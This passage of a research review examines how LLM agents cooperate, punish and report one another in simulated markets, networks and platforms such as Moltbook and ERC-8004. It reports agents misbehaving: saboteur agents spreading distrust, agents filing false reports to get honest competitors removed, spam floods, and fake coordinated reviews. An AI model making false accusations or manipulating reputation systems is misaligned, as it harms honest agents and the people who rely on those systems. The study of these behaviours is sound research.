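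### A market where agents can fine each other

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped each for a unit of another good came out 4 ahead. But an agent that received an offer could also take the goods and send nothing back.

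Each agent could trade only with seven to nine neighbours, who stayed the same throughout the run. It saw its own history with each partner but not what other agents earned. Its instructions were to care only about its own total. From round 51, Ng and Shen added agents programmed to cheat on every trade. There were 4 at first, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they made up almost half of the market.

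Ng and Shen ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules, all of which let agents message each other. Under the costly-sanctions rules, an agent could spend 1 to take 3 from any other agent, neighbour or not, the same rate as in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The program announced each fine to everyone, but the target did not learn who had imposed it. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings, leaving out the programmed cheats.

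| Rules added to communication | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program can carry out trades | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Rewiring: agents can cut links and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance: a regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
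| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market with costly sanctions came last, 43 per cent below the market with communication alone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* also found that contributions fell when agents in groups without a network could fine each other, but only slightly.

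Ng and Shen attribute the low earnings in this market to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave sanctioning to others, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If no agent had fined another, the market would have worked much like the one with communication alone, and agents would have earned about 318 in the first 50 rounds instead of 189. Agents may have fined each other quite often. Every unit spent on a fine destroys 4, so spending about 0.65 units per agent per round would account for the whole difference. The threat of fines may also have discouraged trade. Ng and Shen do not report how many fines the agents imposed, so it is unclear whether agents left sanctioning to others.

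The programmed cheats were not the main problem either. The gap between the two markets was already 129 before any of them arrived, and it stayed between 123 and 137 in each later block of 50 rounds. If honest agents had lost most of this money by paying to fine cheats, the gap should have grown as the cheats multiplied. (With only one run per set of rules, chance could account for some of the difference, though probably not for a gap this large.)

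Agents also did badly in the market with an adjudicator, the only other market where they had to pay to get a cheat punished. Filing a complaint cost 1, and a victim who won received 3. That net gain of 2 was enough to make Dasgupta and Musolesi's reinforcement learners punish, but according to Ng and Shen, agents in this market rarely filed complaints, because of the fee and a further fine of 2 for an invalid complaint. In the market with a regulator, fines on cheats cost the other agents nothing, and the market did slightly better than the one with communication alone.

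This did not test the lattice mechanism, though. Agents could not copy higher earners because they did not know who earned more, and all the honest agents had the same model and instructions. Each agent could trade with about half of the others from the start and could fine all of them. Ng and Shen did not measure whether honest traders or punishers formed clusters.

### Why mediation came first

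At the start of the mediation run, the agents proposed rules for the mediator, a program, and voted on them. Either side of a trade could then hand its part to the mediator. If both did, the mediator exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. The service was free, and agents used it for 58 per cent of trades. Honest agents did not cheat each other in the remaining trades either, which Ng and Shen attribute to the option of using the mediator.

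Mediation avoids the second-order free-rider problem because an agent that uses the mediator protects its own goods immediately, whereas a fine mostly benefits the cheat's future partners. Agents with mediation made fewer trades than agents with communication alone (8,330 compared with 12,563) but earned more, perhaps because their partners delivered more often.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs that used a language model to spread distrust. The most effective version lowered honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent, to 1350, which is still more than they earned with communication alone against the simple cheats.

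The mediator's design comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four games for two or three players. All the models defected when they played a game only once. Mediation and contracts worked best, while repeated play helped much less when co-players varied. That last result suggests that stable partners help, but games this small have no neighbourhoods in which players can cluster, and none of the mechanisms tested was a costly fine.

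Contracts did worse than communication alone in Ng and Shen's market. Agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, and the extra steps of contracting reduced trades to 2,717. A mechanism that works in a two-choice game may be too cumbersome for a busy market.

### Cutting ties to cheats

Rewiring let agents in the market cut links to cheats and ask for links to others, guided by public reputation scores. It came second, 12 per cent above communication alone. The scores alone left agents 9 per cent worse off than communication did, so the benefit probably came from being able to change partners.

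Ng and Shen took the idea from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini played games in pairs. The agents began with no links. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner, gave it a score between −1 and 1, and decided whether to keep the partner for later. Agents could also gossip about each other. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. Participating in the energy-saving programme counted as cooperation, as did a successful investment in the investment game.

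| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperators with good reputations formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated. Agents without reputations could also form links, but they formed few in the prisoner's dilemma and linked to almost anyone in the energy-saving programme. Agents therefore needed a way to judge partners as well as the ability to choose them.

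The agents formed these clusters by seeking out partners they already trusted, whereas clusters on the lattice depend on copying. Clusters may form more easily this way among language models, which can read a partner's record. Choosing partners also lets agents enforce cooperation without paying a fee, because they can drop a cheat and avoid further losses. The study had no fines, so it cannot show whether clusters formed this way would also protect agents that pay to punish.

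Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let eight agents keep, drop or add links over 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. Agents saw what their neighbours had done but not what those neighbours had earned, and they could not punish. In groups that mixed four small models, cooperation averaged 66 per cent when the starting network was small-world, 70 per cent when it was scale-free and 76 per cent when it was random.

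Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure, but the networks also differed in how many links they had. Agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours in the small-world network, 3.5 in the scale-free one and 2.5 in the random one. Each agent had only seven others to link to, so the small-world network was almost complete. The theory that cooperation is easier with fewer partners fits the results at least as well as an advantage of randomness does.

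The agents' links became more clustered as the game went on, especially among cooperative models. When all eight agents ran on Gemma 3, which often defected, they lost links and their clusters thinned out. The wording of the instructions affected cooperation more than the starting network did. Cooperation was 65 per cent with neutral instructions, 89 per cent when agents were told to maximise their own wealth and 93 per cent when they were told to maximise society's.

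### Who watches whom

On the lattice, each agent observes the same agents whose actions affect its payoff. Ilami and Heydari (2026) separated these two relationships in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played games in which all ten affected each other's payoffs. The researchers varied only whose past actions each agent could observe. An agent with no observation links saw only a summary of the group's last result. The links never revealed earnings, and agents could not send messages or punish.

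The whole study comprises 1,080 episodes of 20 rounds each, in six games. Comparing network layouts took 288 of these, with 12 runs of each game in each of four layouts. Every layout had 40 one-way links:

- In the hub layout, a few agents had many more links than the rest.
- In the regular layout, all agents had the same number.
- In the well-mixed layout, the links ran across the whole group.
- In the barbell layout, the agents formed two tight communities joined by a bridge.

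In the public goods game, agents could contribute up to 20 tokens a round. The pool was multiplied by 5 and split among all ten agents, so a contributor got back half of each token they put in. The table includes two extremes from another part of the study, no links and all 90 possible links. The last column gives the average contribution that the payoffs imply. In both columns, early rounds count slightly more than late ones.

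| Observation links | Group payoff | Implied contribution (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9299 | 66% |
| 40, hub | 8870 | 61% |
| 40, regular | 8761 | 60% |
| 40, well-mixed | 8032 | 53% |
| 40, barbell | 6189 | 35% |
| All 90 | 5514 | 29% |

The agents contributed most when they could not see each other. With 40 links, they did worst in the barbell layout, which has two tight communities. The barbell also came last in the other two games where private and common interests conflict, although in one of them it was almost level with the regular layout. Across the three games, the group's payoff was 13 to 33 per cent lower in the barbell than in the best layout. In the games where agents mainly had to coordinate, the layout made no clear difference.

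The agents copied the peers they observed. When the peers an agent could see contributed 1 token more on average, the agent contributed about 0.4 tokens more in the next round, controlling for its own earlier contributions. Agents it could not see had almost no influence. But the agents copied their peers' contributions without knowing what those contributions had earned.

Ilami and Heydari think tight communities failed to protect contributors because the agents had no preference for successful strategies. Each community instead reinforced whatever most of its members were doing, which in this game was contributing little. The two researchers describe this as a reversal of the usual finding that clusters help cooperation.

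The more basic reason clusters could not have helped is that all ten agents shared one pool, so contributors in one community benefited the other community as much as their own. A cluster of contributors could never earn more than the free-riders, even if agents had copied the highest earners. On the lattice, by contrast, contributions mostly stay near the contributor. The experiment is good evidence that watching a few free-riders can spread free-riding, at least with this small model, but it did not test whether having local partners helps.

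### Fixed neighbours on a lattice and a ring

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, did give their agents local partners. They repeated the Spanish experiment described earlier, replacing the students with language models but keeping the same lattice, uneven network and payoffs. The instructions called the two choices green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Each agent saw what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round, but could not punish them.

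Nine open models behaved very differently on the same lattice. One version of Llama 4 came closest to people's overall level of cooperation, so the researchers used it for their main comparisons.

| Average cooperation | People, fixed neighbours | People, reshuffled | Agents, fixed neighbours | Agents, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

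Agents with fixed neighbours cooperated about 5 percentage points more on the lattice and 5 points less on the uneven network. This falls well short of the strong protection of cooperation that simulations with copying predict. As among people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off.

The agents responded to what their neighbours did, often more strongly than people. On the lattice, agents that had just defected reacted in the opposite direction from people who had just defected. The analysis compares agents' choices with their neighbours' choices, not their earnings, so we cannot tell whether agents copied neighbours that earned more. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also do not report clusters of cooperators.

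The agents were also much more alike than the people. On the lattice, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points among agents and 17 among people. This could matter for punishment, because clustering can separate punishers from second-order free-riders only if agents differ in how readily they punish.

An older experiment found that fixed ties did not help language models on a ring either. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiment by Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling the models to pretend to be human. With two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than on a fixed ring, whereas people had cooperated more on the fixed ring.

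GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the ratio and the number of neighbours. In larger groups of 25, GPT-4 followed part of the human pattern. It cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours and the ratio was above two, and much less on denser rings. GPT-4 may therefore have responded to the payoffs described in its instructions without benefiting from stable partners. Agents saw their neighbours' points and choices but could not fine them. These results are evidence that the human result need not carry over to AI agents, but they are weaker evidence of how agents behave now, because both models are far behind current ones.

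### Network shape and well-connected agents

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) had 50 agents with different personalities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The agents ran on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and each agent's instructions described one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. An agent chose separately for each neighbour, so it could defect against one and cooperate with another, but it had no option to use costly punishment.

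Cooperation here means the share of links on which both agents cooperated. The table also shows the average number of steps between two agents and the clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are linked to each other.

| Network | Cooperation, 20 rounds | Cooperation, 100 rounds | Clustering coefficient | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 47.8% | 52.1% | 0.09 | 3.0 |
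| Small-world, few random links | 45.6% | 45.6% | 0.34 | 3.6 |
| Small-world, many random links | 36.7% | 44.4% | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 46.9% | 0.26 | 2.5 |

The network measurements do not support Qiu's conclusion that tight local clusters protect cooperation in the regular network and that shortcuts let defection spread in the others. The regular network has the least clustering of the four, and its agents are closer together than those in the small-world network with few random links. It was probably a random network in which every agent had four neighbours, not a lattice. Its advantage may come from the equal number of neighbours or from something else that the comparison did not isolate.

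When Qiu removed information on how often neighbours cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45 to 25 per cent. Removing an agent's own history with each partner made almost no difference. The agents thus seem to have followed the local norm more than they returned favours, and they did not need to know who earned the most to follow it. Groups of linked cooperators appeared in the regular network but were less stable in the small-world network with many random links.

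The personality of a few well-connected agents affected cooperation more than the shape of the network did. In the scale-free network, Qiu gave the five agents with the most links the same personality. Cooperation was 67.5 per cent when all five were the sociable "Consul" type, 28.0 per cent when all five were the ambitious "Commander" type, and 43.8 per cent when personalities were random.

Part of this effect is direct, since hubs play in a large share of the games in such a network. Agents could also see each partner's personality type, and even agents without a personality adjusted their play to that label. Even so, an owner who controls a handful of popular agents could apparently do a lot to raise or lower cooperation around them. It is less clear whether well-connected agents could do the same by punishing, since they might have to pay for many fines.

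### Copying higher earners, and the missing experiment

None of these studies had a rule that made agents copy neighbours with higher payoffs. *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, by de Curtò and de Zarzà, tests a design that includes such a rule. Forty agents on a network played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 steps. After every step, the program adjusted each agent's tendency to cooperate by combining the lattice models' copying formula, the agent's response to its own payoffs, and advice from a language model.

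Cooperation peaked at 80 per cent with the full rule and at 55 per cent when the language model alone determined the changes. When the researchers forced 15 per cent of the agents to defect at step 30, the agents with the full rule recovered within eight steps, while those guided only by the language model did not react. In runs without this disturbance, cooperation reached a high level only when the agents' initial willingness to cooperate averaged more than about 35 per cent.

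The comparison removed copying and learning from one's own payoffs at the same time, so it does not show how much copying alone contributed. It does suggest that a group of language-model agents can behave more like the lattice models if its operator adds the rules those models assume. Small-world networks produced the most cooperation. There were no fines, so the copying rule could not benefit punishers.

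No published study appears to have placed language-model agents on a lattice and let them pay to fine one another.

| Study | Who makes the choices | Partners | Copying of higher earners | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Shen | language models | 7 to 9 fixed neighbours | no | agents pay to fine anyone |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | language models following set strategies | groups of four | yes, by the program | agents pay to fine |
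| Yang and colleagues | reinforcement learners | lattice | no | imposed by the rules at no cost to agents |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | language models | lattice | possible, but not tested | none |
| de Curtò and de Zarzà | a fixed rule with advice from a language model | network of 40 | yes, by the program | none |

The expense of running the models need not prevent such an experiment. If each of 625 agents on a lattice decided once per round whether to contribute and once whether to fine, 150 rounds would take 187,500 model calls, fewer than the roughly 216,000 that Ilami and Heydari made. In the simulation by Helbing and colleagues, cooperators who punished had replaced most of those who did not by iteration 150, though on a far larger lattice. A lattice of only 625 agents would need several runs. Half of the runs should reshuffle the neighbours every round, since otherwise nobody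 could tell whether punishers survived because of their local ties or because the model was inclined to punish anyway.

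## Agent platforms: peer reports, removal and actual connections

In experiments, researchers choose each agent's partners and decide whether it can impose fines. On working platforms, both depend on designers and the agents' owners. Moltbook, one of the best-studied platforms, is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post, comment, vote on posts and gather in topic communities, while their owners mostly watch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

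Moltbook agents cannot fine each other, but they do object to each other's behaviour.

### Objections on Moltbook

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents to see how agents respond to posts that might prompt others to act. A program flagged 7,173 posts (18.4 per cent) because they contained words such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to". It also sorted the comments by keyword. Phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" counted as norm enforcement, and other word lists identified endorsements and insults.

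Comments on flagged posts included a larger share of warnings and a slightly smaller share of endorsements than comments on other posts. Most comments in both groups were neutral, and insults were rare.

The method is crude. Words like "use" appear in plenty of harmless advice, and posts with commands may more often be about software, a topic where words like "risky" come up anyway. The comments may also be unrepresentative, since Manik and Wang had about one comment for every seven posts, whereas an archive of the platform's first 3.5 days contains more than eight comments per post.

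Spam was a clearer case of agents breaking a norm. In February 2026, agents began trading a token by publishing posts in a machine-readable format called mbc-20. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity by 148,335 agents and found that such posts made up 57 per cent of more than a million. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, 96 per cent of that day's total.

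Feng and colleagues selected 160 communities whose descriptions did not mention trading or cryptocurrency, and searched them for posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. They found 886 posts, including 305 complaints, of which 217 objected directly and 88 only hinted at annoyance.

| Communities not about trading | Number | Discussed the flood | Complained about it |
|---|---|---|---|
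| Received trading posts | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| Received none | 113 | 60 | 30 |

Feng and colleagues report complaint rates of 70 and 50 per cent, but these count only communities that discussed the flood. As a share of all communities, the rates are 45 and 27 per cent. The platform also had only about one complaint for every 2,000 trading posts, not counting complaints in comments.

All of these objections were only words, which took nothing from the offending agent. The objector also gave up almost nothing to make them, so they are not costly punishment. Neither study measured whether an agent behaved differently after others had objected.

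*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that peer feedback changes what agents post. The researchers divided each agent's posts into successive blocks of ten and compared the highest-scoring posts in each block with the lowest-scoring ones. If agents learned from votes, their next ten posts should have resembled the successful ones more closely, but they did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either. The researchers conclude that an agent's content depends mainly on its model or initial instructions.

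Feng and colleagues found that agents, especially popular ones, tended to post more after their most successful post, as measured by votes, and that their posts then matched their self-descriptions less well. But that match weakened over time anyway, so votes may not have caused the decline. A penalty that took away something an agent needed for its task might have more effect than a low score.

Some of the objections may not have come from agents. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent. Even when an agent wrote an objection, its owner may have told it to watch for spam.

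### Who deals with whom on Moltbook

Punishing cooperators on the lattice have few partners, keep the same ones, share many of them with their neighbours, and copy only players they also play with. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) maps who replied to whom in the platform's first 3.5 days. We can check some of these features in that network, which has 5,981 agents and 70,145 one-way links.

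Counting replies in either direction, agents had contact with an average of about 21 others. But the median agent replied to only one, while a few replied to a great many. Very active agents mostly interacted with inactive ones, so the network looks more like hubs with spokes than a grid.

Contacts seldom lasted. Only about 20 per cent of the links ran in both directions, and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. Feng and colleagues found a mutual commenting rate of 2.9 per cent over the first month. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found that discussions on Reddit went much deeper and lasted much longer than those on Moltbook. Li and colleagues also found that the most influential agents changed from day to day. An agent that paid to fine a stranger here would probably not meet that stranger again, so any improvement in the stranger's behaviour would benefit other agents.

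It is harder to judge how often agents share contacts, because two measures give very different results. For the average agent in Holtz's network, 47 per cent of the possible pairs among its contacts had also dealt with each other. A second measure, which gives more weight to agents with many contacts, is only 4.3 per cent. The gap would arise if most agents shared contacts only through hubs. For example, an agent whose only contacts are two popular posters scores 100 per cent on the first measure if those two have ever replied to each other.

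Two other samples give mixed evidence on clustering. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped 17,417 agents and 161,320 links. They found more clustering than in random networks with the same number of links per agent, but most patterns linking three agents were rarer. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a clustering coefficient of only 0.109, with about four contacts per agent.

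Replies also show who notices whom, which is different from whose behaviour affects whose payoff. The trading posts took attention away from everything else on Moltbook, and agents complained even in communities where no trading posts had appeared. If an agent spoils a resource that the whole platform shares, a cluster of well-behaved agents cannot keep the benefits of its good behaviour to itself.

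### Coordinators, marketplaces and chosen partners

Many deployed agents work in teams and never interact with unfamiliar agents. A coordinator agent splits up a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, reports that designs with central control were the most common in 2025 among published case studies from one development platform. Coding agents from four major providers also use a main agent that delegates work to subagents. Other arrangements include agents that debate each other, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that products typically combine two or three arrangements.

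A worker in such a team has one fixed partner, the coordinator, for the length of the task, and no neighbours among the other workers unless the designer connects them. It also has little use for costly fines, because one owner usually pays for the whole team, so no worker profits from doing less, and the coordinator can rewrite a bad worker's instructions or stop using it. Some teams also include what Weber calls guardrail agents, which check agents' actions against rules and can block them.

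Agents with different owners are more likely to meet in marketplaces. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a research environment for such markets, designed to let every agent find and contact every other, which is close to a well-mixed population. In practice, though, agents may not use all of these connections. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) covers 11.64 million payments made over 30 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. Most were small, repeated purchases, spread over many sellers relative to the number of buyers. Repeated purchases could create lasting partnerships, but these totals do not show how often the same buyer returned to the same seller.

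Trading networks can be sparse even when anyone may trade with anyone. In the simulated market of *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025), language-model agents had an average of 4.48 trading partners, compared with 3.02 in real records from the data market Ocean Protocol. Both averages are close to the lattice's four neighbours, but one seller in the simulation had 192 partners. Links connect only buyers with sellers, so two partners of the same agent never trade with each other.

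| Setting | Few partners | The same partners | Partners who share partners | Copying from partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coordinator and workers | yes, for workers | for the length of a task | no, unless workers are connected | no, the coordinator instructs them |
| Moltbook | for most agents, but not for hubs | rarely | partly, perhaps through hubs | little sign of it |
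| Marketplaces | for most agents, but not for large sellers | possibly | not directly | not measured |

None of these settings has all four features. The theory suggests that shared partners are the easiest to do without. Changing partners and copying from strangers are more serious obstacles.

However, agents can form lasting ties if their designers give them the means. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents with memories contact anyone through public posts, private messages or group chats. The agents had personalities but no goals. The researchers ran the same simulation ten times, for at least 65 hours each.

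Almost all the agents talked at first. Pairs that had been in touch for less than seven hours in a row fell silent in the next hour 57 per cent of the time, and silent pairs rarely resumed contact. Pairs that reached seven hours usually kept talking. In all ten runs, communication narrowed to a small number of lasting pairs, some of which formed in several runs. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air kept more lasting partners than agents running on other models.

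Memory and private messages may explain part of the difference from Moltbook, though the experiment had far fewer agents and did not test either factor alone. Lasting pairs are useful for returning favours, but the clusters that protect punishers on the lattice give each player several cooperating neighbours. Alisch and colleagues' agents also had nothing to gain or lose, so the pairs may not last once one partner can profit by cheating the other.

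### How strategies spread between deployed agents

A lattice player changes strategy by copying a neighbour. Deployed agents change mainly because somebody gives them a different model, prompt or set of tools, and that person can copy a setup from anywhere, not only from the agent's neighbours.

The Moltbook agents in Manik and Wang's study ran on OpenClaw, a framework with a public registry called ClawHub where agents can get skills (reusable packages of instructions or code). *SoK* (2026), a survey of such packages, reports that the registry grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks. OpenClaw also encourages agents to write their own skills. A skill for punishing or ignoring spammers could therefore reach thousands of agents that had never met.

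Copied instructions change an agent's behaviour, at least in experiments. When Alisch and colleagues gave an agent another agent's personality prompt, its measured behaviour moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the other agent's. Copying the other agent's memories had a slightly larger effect.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who copy whichever setups earn most. Each of 512 users chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, selfish or collective. The models had written strategies for both attitudes in advance, first in plain language and then as computer code, so the simulation could run hundreds of agents without calling a model in every round.

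The program put users into random groups for games of 20 rounds. Each user then compared payoffs with a random user from the whole population and switched to that user's model and attitude with a probability set by the copying formula from the lattice simulations. Users also occasionally changed model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size.

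The table shows the last 100 generations. The final column gives the group's total payoff on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible result) to 100 per cent (the best). In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the shared-resource game, taking too much destroys the stock.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
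| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the payoff column also shows the share of players who contributed. In large groups, that share fell to 4 per cent, below the 11 per cent of users with a collective attitude. Many collective strategies call for contributing only if enough others do, so a few selfish agents can stop the rest from contributing.

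Payoffs explain part of the effect of group size. The synergy factor was 2 in both cases, so a contributor lost 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that chance sometimes fills a small group with cooperative agents. Such a group does well, and other users copy its members. This hardly ever happens in groups of 64.

These simulations had no punishment and no network. Users played with and copied random others, so the population was well-mixed. If some setups had included paying to fine others, second-order free-riders would have had their usual advantage. Willis and colleagues did not test whether results improve when users copy only those they deal with. They conclude that large groups need supporting institutions, such as reputation systems, communication or limits on what agents may do.

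Real owners may be less attentive to payoffs. They may stay with a familiar brand or find switching troublesome, as Willis and colleagues acknowledge. Some also run many agents. Of the agents registered under a shared standard on the Ethereum blockchain, 58.5 per cent belong to 1 per cent of the owner accounts. When such an owner changes a prompt, hundreds of agents can change together.

Common ownership can also remove the dilemma. In a group of five with a synergy factor of 3.8, a contribution of 1 returns 0.76 to each member. An owner with two agents in that group gets back 1.52 and so gains by contributing, even without fines.

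### Reports that can remove an agent

Platforms that punish users are more likely to suspend an account than to let users fine each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three platforms on which agents could report each other for breaking the rules and the platform could remove a reported agent. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

- On the marketing platform, agents wrote advertisements and competed for the votes of simulated users.
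- On the chatbot platform, pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer.
- On the fishing platform, agents harvested fish from a shared lake, which overfishing could empty.

Each run lasted 15 rounds. Half of the agents usually followed the rules, and the other half were prone to break them. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of the second group on harmful advice or insecure code unrelated to these platforms. They told the others to win at all costs, and in some cases added hints or direct instructions to misuse the reporting system.

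Under the simplest rule, the platform immediately removed every reported agent. On the marketing and chatbot platforms, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators when the specially trained bad agents were present. The bad agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so.

The rule worked better on the fishing platform, where the same kind of bad agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the reporter gains. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, even one that broke no rule. In a shared fishery, removing an agent that overfishes helps everyone who remains, including the reporter. But bad agents told to win by any means filed false reports there too, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

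#### Checking the reports

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four rules that looked at the evidence before removing anyone:

- *Checking.* A small language model examined each report, and the platform removed the reported agent only if the model confirmed the violation.
- *Checking with removal of the reporter.* If a report failed the check, the platform removed the agent that had filed it.
- *Reputation.* Reports from agents with a good record counted for more, and the platform ran a check only when the reports against an agent carried enough weight.
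- *Escalating reputation.* This worked in the same way, but every further false report cost the reporter more influence than the last.

The table shows how well each rule separated violators from compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns are for the specially trained bad agents, and the last column gives the range over all twelve combinations of platform and type of bad agent.

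| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest and highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74–3.14 |
| Checking | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92–5.07 |
| Checking with removal of the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72–6.83 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25–7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77–4.47 |

Removing reporters produced some of the best results and also the worst one. It worked very well against agents that constantly filed false reports, because those reports soon got them removed. But honest agents and the model that checks their reports also make mistakes, and the rule punished one honest error as severely as repeated, deliberate false reports.

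Escalating reputation was the most consistent, ranking first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. Filing a false report reduced the weight of an agent's later reports but never led to the agent's removal.

Under the plain reputation rule, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a weight of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a weight of 0.67, which is just enough to trigger a check alone. The escalating rule replaces f, the number of false reports, with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets how much more a false report counts than a true one. With k at 3, an agent that files one true report for every false one loses almost all of its possible influence under the escalating rule, but keeps about half under the plain rule. After three reports of each kind, its weight is 0.21 under the escalating rule and 0.56 under the plain one. After ten of each,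 the weights are 0.07 and 0.52.

The simulation simplifies in ways that probably favour all five rules. Removed agents could not come back under another name. Nobody attacked the checking model directly, which Ye and Steinhardt mention as a limitation. On the other hand, half of the simulated accounts were rule-breakers, and few real platforms would have that many.

Reporting was also free, apart from the consequences of a false report. The experiment therefore shows a lot about how agents use a free sanction but little about whether they would pay to punish.

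### Peer reviews in a working market

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, went live in January 2026. It includes a registry where clients can publicly rate the agents they have used, even when those agents belong to strangers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, which came to more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

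| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with valid details and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once those reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of fabricating or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the scores are not a usable sign of trust in their present form. Reviewers use different scales, one extreme rating can shift an agent's average, and few ratings come with proof that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. The standard forbids agents from rating themselves, but an owner can open other accounts and rate the agent from those.

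A low cost of punishing helps punishers on the lattice, where they fine only defectors, but on an agent platform it helps anyone who wants to damage a competitor. Similarly, when Szolnoki and Perc let defectors fine contributors, they found that these fines did the most harm when they cost little to impose.

### Why harsher penalties fail here

In Helbing and colleagues' model, punishers never fine a contributor by mistake, and heavier fines lower cooperation only if the punishers are defectors. On a platform that relies on reports, heavier penalties also do harm when agents are punished because of mistakes or false accusations.

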